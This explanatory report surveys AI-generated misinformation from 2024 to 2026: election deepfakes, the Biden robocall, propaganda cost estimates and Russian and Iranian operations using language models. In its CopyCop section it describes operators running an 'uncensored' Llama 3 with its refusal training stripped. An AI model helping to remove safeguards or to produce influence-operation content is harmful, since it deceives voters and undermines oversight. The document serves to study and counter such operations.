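# Misinformation after generative AI: how the risks changed from 2024 to 2026 and which countermeasures have been tried

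## Terms, tools and forecasts before 2024

Generative AI refers to computer models that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Laboratories had built such models for years, but the public began using them widely only in late 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion and the chatbot ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, made them easy to use. Both take instructions in plain language and respond within seconds. Worry about false information followed almost at once, and the elections due in 2024 added to it. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) notes that 64 countries were to hold elections that year, with about half the world's population able to vote. By the start of 2024, two opposed forecasts had been published: that convincing fakes would flood the elections, and that very little would change.

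### Definitions

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false. Farooq and de Vreese use "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods spread with harmless or unknown intentions. The broader definition is more practical because an anonymous poster's intentions are usually unknown.

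A deepfake is audio, an image or a video, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. In March 2022, a crude deepfake circulated in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. A cheapfake misleads without AI, for example by putting a new caption on old footage or cropping a photograph to remove inconvenient details. Von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025), in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that footage taken out of context can be slightly more credible than a deepfake on the same issue.

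*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of an influence operation: an attempt, by secret or deceptive means, to sway what a chosen group of people think. The content need not be false. In 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The protests were real, but the agency concealed that it had organised them.

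### How the generators work

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (sometimes hundreds of billions), trained on an immense collection of text. During training, the network predicts the next word, and software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. A second, much cheaper stage, called fine-tuning, continues the training on a small set of examples, such as instructions properly carried out. Goldstein and colleagues illustrate the progress of these models with the opening "The meaning of life is". A 2011 model continued it with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", while by 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could complete it in fluent, if vague, English. Nothing in the training guarantees truth, so language models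 also make things up, which is a serious defect for most users but only a minor one for a propagandist.

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports of wages and quotas at Russian propaganda firms to estimate how much money language models could save such operations. A human-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44, while a post of the same length from a commercial model cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024. Few operators would post such text unread, so Musser also modelled an employee who reviews the model's drafts. If reviewing is α times as fast as writing, and a share p of the drafts is usable, using the model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. For example, if a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer and three in four drafts are usable, each draft costs about 9 cents of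 labour and, on a generous estimate, 1 cent of computing. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 13 cents per usable post, a saving of about 70%. Over ten million posts, the saving is roughly $3 million, which agrees with Musser's own simulations.

The company that runs a model can watch for propagandists and close their accounts, but Musser found that this adds little to their costs once they can download a free model instead. If the free model performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

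Voice cloning can be done with a method taken from language models. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treats speech as a kind of text. A compression program first cuts the sound into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, so ten seconds of speech become a table of 750 rows and eight columns. The model, trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, receives the words to be spoken and the codes of a three-second recording of someone's voice. It predicts the first code of each slice in sequence and fills in the other seven, and a decoder turns the finished table back into sound. The result reproduces the voice, emotion and room echo of the recording. Earlier systems needed high-quality recordings or extra training to imitate a new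 voice. The developers of a successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), say it reached human parity. By mid-2023 several available tools needed only a minute of recorded speech, and criminals were among the early users. One elderly couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars to a caller they believed was their son.

Image generators have used more than one design. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures, a second classifies them as real or generated, and each improves by training against the other. Diffusion models, the design behind Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture remains. Video generators extend this method to a series of frames, which is harder because the frames must also fit together. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative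 AI on Social Media*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the tools available in 2023. Altering an image took seconds, and deepfake video, once prohibitively expensive, could be made on a personal laptop. Video made from a written description alone was still short and rough.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between fakes that AI made cheaper and fakes that it made possible. Skilled Photoshop users could already make almost anything look real, so AI mainly made fake political images cheaper to produce. Convincing real-time voice clones were new. They can also do harm in a single phone call, whereas a political falsehood has to spread much further to do harm.

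### From production to consequences

Before a false claim can change an election, someone has to make it (production), it has to reach people (distribution), some of them have to believe it (persuasion), and the belief has to affect what they do (consequences). Evidence about one step does not settle whether the next one happens. Much of the argument about AI and misinformation comes from people who have measured production and drawn conclusions about consequences.

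The best-known fake of 2023 shows that a fake can spread without being well made. An AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief panic on social media and moved the stock market before the local fire department denied the story. The picture was poor, with fence bars that merged into one another. An old photograph of a bombing might have had the same effect, since Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the picture's spread to a paid verification badge that made the account look like a news organisation, and to reposts from verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers.

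Reach does not prove persuasion. Researchers commonly count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider inadequate proxies for influence. They cite a study that compared American Twitter users who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on political attitudes. People can also change a belief without changing their vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)*, review studies in which fact-checks reliably made people's beliefs more accurate but barely changed their feelings about candidates or their voting intentions. Those studies tested corrections, so they apply to falsehoods only by analogy, though the analogy is fair.

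A fake can also do harm without persuading anyone. An operation that aims to distract needs only people's attention. A deepfake that viewers find implausible can still lower their opinion of the politician in it, according to work that von Sikorski and Hameleers summarise. A campaign that platforms expose may leave people suspicious of genuine sources. Neither view counts nor measures of belief are therefore enough to establish what effect a fake had.

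### The alarmed forecast

The most cited warning is the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). In September and October 2023, the Forum asked 1,490 people from business, government, universities and civil society to rate 34 global risks. They rated misinformation and disinformation the most severe risk over the next two years, with an average score of 4.7 out of 7. Asked to pick up to five risks likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2024, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, second only to extreme weather. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked only 29th on the two-year list, so respondents were far more worried about AI-generated misinformation than about AI in general.

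The Forum argued that making convincing fakes no longer took special skill, and that propagandists could tailor them to particular groups and spread them through private messaging apps, where they are hard to trace. It expected several campaigns at once to overwhelm the platforms' moderators, and said that labelling a fake "AI-generated" would not stop it from stirring emotion. It concluded that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes" and, in the worst cases, lead to violence or state collapse.

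The survey has limits as a forecast because it recorded how severe people thought a risk would be rather than its probability, and its main category covered every kind of false information, with or without AI. The argument's first step, that production is cheap, is well documented, but the later claims about reach and effect come with little evidence.

Goldstein and colleagues had published a more careful version a year earlier, and its predictions are easier to check. They expected more groups to try propaganda as the price fell, and firms that sell it to gain business. They also expected foreign operators to stop giving themselves away through misused idioms, and investigators, who often identify fake accounts by their repeated text, to have less of it to find. Chatbots might argue with targets one by one. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful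 to propagandists, but said it was unclear how propagandists would use them.

### The sceptical forecast

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier answered fears that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already abundant, free and easy to find, but the average internet user still saw very few. People who see many tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they seek them out. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited time and attention, which AI does not increase.

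Suppose a reader sees 300 items a day, 3 of them false, and the producers of false items double their output overnight. If the feed were a random sample of everything published, and 1% of that had been false, the reader would now see about 6 false items a day. But feeds show posts from friends and followed accounts, and posts that ranking software predicts the reader will open. If 30,000 false items competed for those 3 places yesterday, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being shown. If 60,000 compete for the same 3 places today, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance, and the reader still sees 3.

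The number of false stories people consume would rise if they wanted more on some subject, or in some language, than already existed. Simon and colleagues accept this in principle but see no evidence of such a shortage. The number would also rise if new false items ranked above true ones. This is easiest on services like TikTok, where, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, ranking depends on the content rather than on who made it. Synthetic videos there had already drawn tens of millions of views by mid-2023. A third possibility is that AI makes distribution cheaper, for example by running thousands of believable accounts. That would matter more than cheap text, since Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Finally, people who lose trust in the news during a crisis may start to seek out false stories they used to scroll past.

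Averages can also hide large differences between readers. Goldstein and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news around the 2016 American election. If 100 readers saw an average of 3 false items a day with the same split, one reader would see 240 of the 300 false items, and the other 99 would see about 0.6 each. Doubling would bring those 99 readers to about 1.2 false items a day, but the heavy consumer could not reach 480 with a feed of only 300 items a day.

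The fear about quality is about what those few items can do once people see them. Simon and colleagues reply that producers could already make their material look more professional and often chose not to, perhaps because polish makes it seem less authentic. They add that AI can also help reliable journalism and that reliable items are far more common, so misinformation would benefit more overall only if its appeal grew 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. For example, with 297 true items and 3 false ones, making the true items 1% more appealing has about as much effect as making the false ones 99% more appealing. The arithmetic is sound for totals, but it weighs every item equally, and a single false message about where or when to vote could matter more than a hundred accurate ones about the weather.

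Simon and colleagues argue that personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and that generative AI does not improve the advertising systems that deliver them. They add that political advertising has small effects and that tailoring it brings little consistent benefit. They also observe that language models had no direct information about the people they were writing for. Of their three answers, this was the most likely to be weakened by technical progress, because it relied partly on what the models of 2023 lacked. In a footnote, they set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots could befriend people and later mislead them. Experiments in 2025 would at least measure how persuasive a conversation with a chatbot can be.

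The paper also acknowledges two further limits. It mostly set aside a fourth fear, that chatbots would misinform people who asked honest questions, because it found no clear way for such mistakes to pose a significant risk to society. Its evidence also came mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so it could not rule out greater harm elsewhere. India, Indonesia and Mexico were all due to vote in 2024. In a separate Forum survey of business leaders, misinformation ranked first among the risks facing India over the next two years, 11th for Mexico and 18th for Indonesia.

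## 2024: fewer election deepfakes than forecast

The first test of the forecasts came on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of the state's Democrats received a phone call from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice discouraged them from voting on Tuesday and told them to "save your vote for the November election". In fact, a primary only chooses a party's candidate, and anyone who votes in one can vote again in November. The call set off a brief panic about what the rest of the year would bring, but by December most of the researchers who had kept count thought that very little of what people feared had happened.

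### The New Hampshire robocall

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies in the United States, pieced the scheme together from emails, text messages and an interview with the man behind it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. By 10:13 Kramer had two versions of the recording. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the magician said the audio had taken 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. He received $150 for it.

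Distribution took more planning. Kramer gave a calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to make the calls appear to come from the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Biden was not on the ballot because the national party had moved New Hampshire's primary later in the calendar and the state had kept its early date anyway. The firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 on Sunday evening.

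The false number made the call more believable but also helped expose it. At about 6:17 that evening, a man who had just received the message called the number back and reached the former chair, who knew nothing about it. Ten more calls came in by eight. The former chair reported the matter to the state attorney general on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake. Kramer kept quiet for another month, until the magician went to NBC News. He then said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2024), that doing so had been his New Year's resolution. Kramer had earlier worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme.

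On 8 February the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover cloned voices. But the $6 million fine it imposed on Kramer in September was for displaying a false number, which would have been just as illegal if a human impersonator had recorded the message. The FCC charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

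In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. The defence said that the primary was only a straw poll, since the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, but neither argument would help someone who cloned a declared candidate's voice before an ordinary election.

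A civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters, however, succeeded. It required a lower standard of proof, and the court treated the allegations as conceded because Kramer never appeared. In November 2025 a federal judge awarded the three voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

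No one knows whether the call kept anyone from voting. Biden won the primary on write-in votes. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters who sued had realised the call was not from Biden, and had voted. They are unlikely to be representative of those who received the call, since someone who believed the message had less reason to sue.

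Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that a voice impersonator could have made the fake Biden recording about as easily. They are probably right about the cost, but the emails show that AI also made it possible to produce the recording quickly without a skilled impersonator. A man who specialised in card tricks delivered a usable imitation of Biden's voice on a Saturday morning, 76 minutes after receiving the script.

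### Slovakia and Romania

Two other elections come up constantly as proof that AI can swing a vote.

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately denied that the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law imposes a campaign silence just before the vote, which made the clip hard to rebut. Facebook's rule against manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Progressive Slovakia lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, by nearly five percentage points.

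The clip may have moved some votes, but nobody has shown that it moved enough to matter. People who blame it often cite exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but those polls questioned people who had voted after the clip came out. Any votes it cost Šimečka would already be missing from the exit polls, so the gap between those polls and the result is a polling error. Smer had also led most opinion polls that summer.

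Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's entire presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, had come first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The judges relied on intelligence papers that the president had just declassified. These described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become active two weeks before the first round, and a supporter who had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

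In its judgment, the court objected to the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence", in a passage that also covers undeclared funding, but it identified no deepfake. The intelligence papers describe coordinated accounts, paid influencers and the exploitation of TikTok's ranking software, which is AI in the broad sense but not generative AI. On the published evidence, the Romanian case involved hidden funding and paid distribution. It belongs in this history mainly because so many people have classed it as a deepfake case.

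### Counting the deepfakes

Individual cases can make the problem look larger or smaller than it was, so several groups tried to count them. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They sorted the cases by whether the maker had meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to produce without AI.

Of the 78 items, 39 were not meant to deceive. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and campaign material that candidates had translated or polished with AI. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor could have produced something similar to each of the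 39 deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed deepfake in the database had in fact used a hired actor.

A campaign or a foreign government can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that cost would deter most people who want to make a joke or a smear on a whim. Such people seem to have mattered most in Britain's general election of July 2024. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wrote in Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024) that members of the public had made most of the viral misleading AI content in that election, and many of them said it was satire or trolling. The cost argument is therefore a strong answer to the fear of professional propaganda, but a weaker one to the fear that anyone can now make misleading content.

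The institute's researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during that election, and only 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET (2024), a British engineering society. In a May 2024 study, they had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed.

The most quoted number comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, by the company's head of global affairs (Clegg, 2024), reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the main election periods. People often repeat this as "less than 1% of election misinformation was AI", but the total also includes false health cures and celebrity hoaxes. Suppose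 fact-checkers rated 10,000 items false, and 90 of them were AI-made and political. AI political content would then be 0.9% of all misinformation, but if only 2,000 of the 10,000 items were political, it would be 4.5% of political misinformation. Meta did not publish the figures needed to calculate the actual share.

Other counts give AI a higher share. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, which found seven cheapfakes for every AI-made item in the American election, making AI one eighth of the two combined. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. These shares are higher than Meta's partly because they leave out plain false statements in text and speech. All the counts put AI well behind older methods, but they don't support a single percentage.

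### What the counts leave out

Fact-checkers also have limited time, so they pick claims that are spreading, seem harmful and can be checked, rather than a random sample. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) traces Meta's figure to ratings by the company's fact-checking partners, so it gives AI's share of what those partners chose to examine. The figure would be too low if they avoided audio clips because nobody could say for certain whether they were real, and too high if they looked for deepfakes because people were worried about them.

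Some fakes go unrecognised. *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024), the Kofi Annan Foundation's study of the European Parliament campaign, reports that tools for detecting AI-made audio and video had fallen behind those for images. The best available practice was manual review, which cannot cope with large volumes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that WIRED's list may have many gaps. They find some reassurance in a second list, by the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, which has 133 entries but starts in September 2023. That reassurance is limited because both lists depend on somebody noticing a fake, so they will tend to miss the same ones.

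Deepfakes sent privately are even harder to count. The New Hampshire call would not have appeared in any platform's statistics, because it went from one telephone to another. Nor would a voice note passed between family groups on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents even Meta from listening to it. In India, Meta and a group of local organisations set up a WhatsApp tipline where people could forward suspicious recordings, and a special unit examined them for signs of AI. The idea was sensible, but the tipline reached only people who already doubted what they had heard.

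Counting deepfakes also ignores their reach, so one with ten million views counts the same as one with a few hundred. The Turing researchers partly addressed this by counting only viral cases, but that excluded fakes aimed at a small audience, such as the voters of one district. To do better, they would have needed data on who saw what, which only the platforms have. When Stockwell's team published its final report in November 2024, Stockwell called for urgent access to platform data (UKTN, 2024).

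### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the New Hampshire call, twenty of the companies that could have supplied such data publicly committed to an accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. They included makers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI, and the social media companies Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden voice, also signed, but Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular image generators, did not.

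The accord covered convincing AI-generated images, audio and video that faked candidates or election officials, or that misled people about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover false text. The companies promised that for the rest of 2024 they would assess the risks of their own models, develop ways to mark AI content, such as watermarks and provenance metadata, and look for deceptive material on their platforms and respond to it. They also promised to share what they learned, tell the public about their policies and support media literacy. They did not promise to remove deepfakes. The accord set no targets or penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

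Much of what is known about the results therefore comes from the companies. Clegg reported that Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Trump, Harris and their running mates in the month before the American election. Meta had also paid to train European fact-checkers. OpenAI also refused many requests for images of the candidates, and TikTok began to label some AI content automatically. It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the accord. Meta's rule that political advertisers must disclose their use of AI, for instance, took effect in January, before anyone had signed.

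The refusals are also weak evidence that deepfakes were prevented, since many users probably wanted a harmless joke, and those who did not could go to another generator. Outside tests found gaps. Tuquero reports that Meta's tool readily made images that could have supported the false story, spread by Donald Trump and JD Vance, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. The Kofi Annan Foundation called labels on AI-made political content a basic standard that platforms should "at least" meet, and noted that some civil society groups were already doing this with a mix of software and manual work. The companies did many of the things they had promised, but unevenly, and they published too little for outsiders to tell how well the measures worked.

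### What researchers concluded at the end of 2024

Researchers nevertheless agreed that AI played a smaller part in the 2024 elections than forecast. "This was not 'the AI election'," Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, found that AI disinformation campaigns were both rarer and less effective than widely expected. In January 2025, Stockwell told the British Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any 2024 result. Stockwell's main reasons were that there was little misleading AI content compared with, say, false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

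Researchers disagreed about why. Kapoor and Narayanan think that demand limits misinformation, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who helps to run a database of political deepfakes, observed that the fakes mostly exaggerated existing attacks on the candidates, which fits this view. But he also told Tuquero that detection, public warnings and outright bans had "all mattered". If demand was the limit, platforms could drop their safeguards with little effect. If the safeguards helped, the good result in 2024 depended partly on unusual vigilance and is no guide to an election without it. Nobody ran a comparison that would separate the two explanations, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

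A finding of "no conclusive evidence" of an effect is weaker than evidence that there was no effect. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* mentions an earlier Turing study that looked for candidates who had done worse than expected. That method can detect a large loss of support but not a shift of half a point, which is enough to decide some elections, because polls are regularly wrong by more than that. Stockwell thought the risk was greater in local and regional contests, where voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

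Some of the harm was unrelated to election results. Deepfake pornography depicted several British women in politics, and Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office. Other politicians took advantage of the public's suspicion of AI fakes. Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him on a pornography forum. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. This suspicion can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. One British candidate whose profile picture looked edited faced online abuse from people convinced that he did not exist.

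The conclusion also applied only to the tools of the time. Most of the fakes in these counts were cloned voices, altered footage or still images. OpenAI released Sora, its text-to-video generator, to the public on 9 December 2024, after nearly all of the year's elections.

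## From 2024: covert propaganda operations use language models

The people who counted election fakes in 2024 looked mainly for images, audio and video, and the Munich accord did not cover false text. Covert operations, however, used AI mostly to produce text. Five months before the companies signed the accord, a news site with ties to Russia began publishing articles written by a language model.

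### DCWeekly before and after AI

In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian operation. The site looked like an American news outlet, with a professional template and invented journalists. It published more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made the fabricated ones look respectable.

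*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI, using an archive of almost the whole site that the researchers had downloaded before the exposure. Until 20 September 2023, every article was a word-for-word copy from a small group of websites, mainly the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day on, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, but the articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere on the same day. A stray note in one of the articles from 20 September is separate evidence that the site adopted AI then. It said that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News.

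After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the preceding months. A comparison with the weeks just before the switch would have exaggerated the increase, because the site had slowed down sharply by then. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. From April to November the site published 22,889 articles, or roughly 650 a week. The Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That comparison makes DCWeekly's output look more impressive than it was, because its articles were copies or rewrites, and copying already took very little work.

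The greater advantage was probably a wider choice of material, because a model can add a slant to a neutral report, while a site that copies must find sources that already share its slant. Some of DCWeekly's articles contained leftover notes about the instructions, including a description of the text's cynical tone towards the American government and NATO. After the switch, the site drew on Fox News and on Russian state media, which the model translated. AI apparently helped select the stories too, because other leftover notes contained scores for the articles' importance.

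The subjects changed as well. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each article mentioned guns. The average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They also report that the diversity of topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45, measured by entropy, which is zero for an article about a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, so a site with one single-topic article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The new sources are therefore better evidence that coverage broadened.

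The researchers randomly chose 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. They surveyed 880 American adults on how far they agreed with an article's main point and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the site's credibility differed by about one point in a hundred. The operators had increased their output without making it noticeably less convincing. The survey cannot show how many people would have opened these articles unprompted. It also sampled the site's general war coverage, so it provides little evidence about elaborate inventions such as the yacht story.

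### CopyCop

The operators continued after they were exposed. Within months, sites built in the same way, part of a network known as CopyCop or Storm-1516, appeared under the names of supposed newspapers in other American cities. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the American security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's federal election and at least 141 posed as French news outlets. Others belonged to a fictional fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Moscow research centre and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

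The operators register sites in batches and fill them with news that a language model has rewritten. They keep most of these sites in reserve. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had published the network's own false stories or been mentioned on social media by September 2025. To plant a false story, the operators publish it on one of the sites as an exclusive, often with a forged document or a staged interview as evidence. In April 2025, for example, a site called Capital City Daily posted a video in which a supposed member of a Mexican drug cartel said that Ukraine was selling American weapons to cartels. Pro-Russian influencers then share such stories, and other Russian networks repeat them. The model mainly produces the ordinary news around the false stories, while people still choose those stories and arrange for others to spread them.

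DCWeekly had used a model from OpenAI. CopyCop now probably runs its own, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. In uncensored versions, someone has removed the training that made the original refuse certain requests. Recorded Future's evidence includes a script for running models locally, which was visible on screen when Dougan gave an interview to French television. Dougan had also told a Moscow meeting that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train Western models. Recorded Future identified the version partly from a message, left in an article by mistake, that gave the date when the model's knowledge ended. Models often get that date wrong, so the version is less certain than the finding that CopyCop hosts its own model.

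Uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions. Several CopyCop articles contain stray model output, such as requests for clarification or statements that the model cannot visit websites. The network publishes on hundreds of sites and evidently does not check every article.

### OpenAI's disruption reports

Recorded Future studied CopyCop through its websites, but a company that runs a chatbot can also see what propagandists ask it to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, describes five operations the company had cut off in the previous three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and the Israeli company STOIC ran the fifth. The operations used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate text, invent biographies for fake accounts and debug code. Some generated replies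 to their own posts to look as if they had an audience.

OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation has spread:

- **1:** its posts stay in one community on one platform.
- **2:** it is active on several platforms without reaching real communities there, or it reaches several communities on a single platform.
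- **3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **4:** mainstream media pick up its material.
- **5:** celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- **6:** it provokes a government response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

None of the five operations scored above 2. Meta had similarly concluded that week that several operations on its platforms had used AI but were no harder to disrupt as a result, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

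Between January and October 2024, OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks, including some run by hackers. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) identifies four networks that had produced some content about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. All four scored 2, and most of their posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. Of the cases described in detail, a hoax about the use of AI drew the most attention on social media.

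The operations later covered a wider range of subjects. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but it has a commercial interest in it, so its report is a poor reason to dismiss Americans who make the same complaint.

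In October 2026, OpenAI reported two operations that had clearly reached real audiences. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), the company rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4, and these were the first campaigns it had reported that it considered high-impact. Few of the others it had tracked had scored above 1 or 2.

The Russian group ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. The local people it hired wrote most of what it published and apparently believed it was a genuine research body. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in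 which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were small or medium-sized outlets, but one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered.

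That contrast within a single operation suggests that distribution mattered more than the quality of the text. OpenAI also found that, among the campaigns it investigated, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex ones from before generative AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

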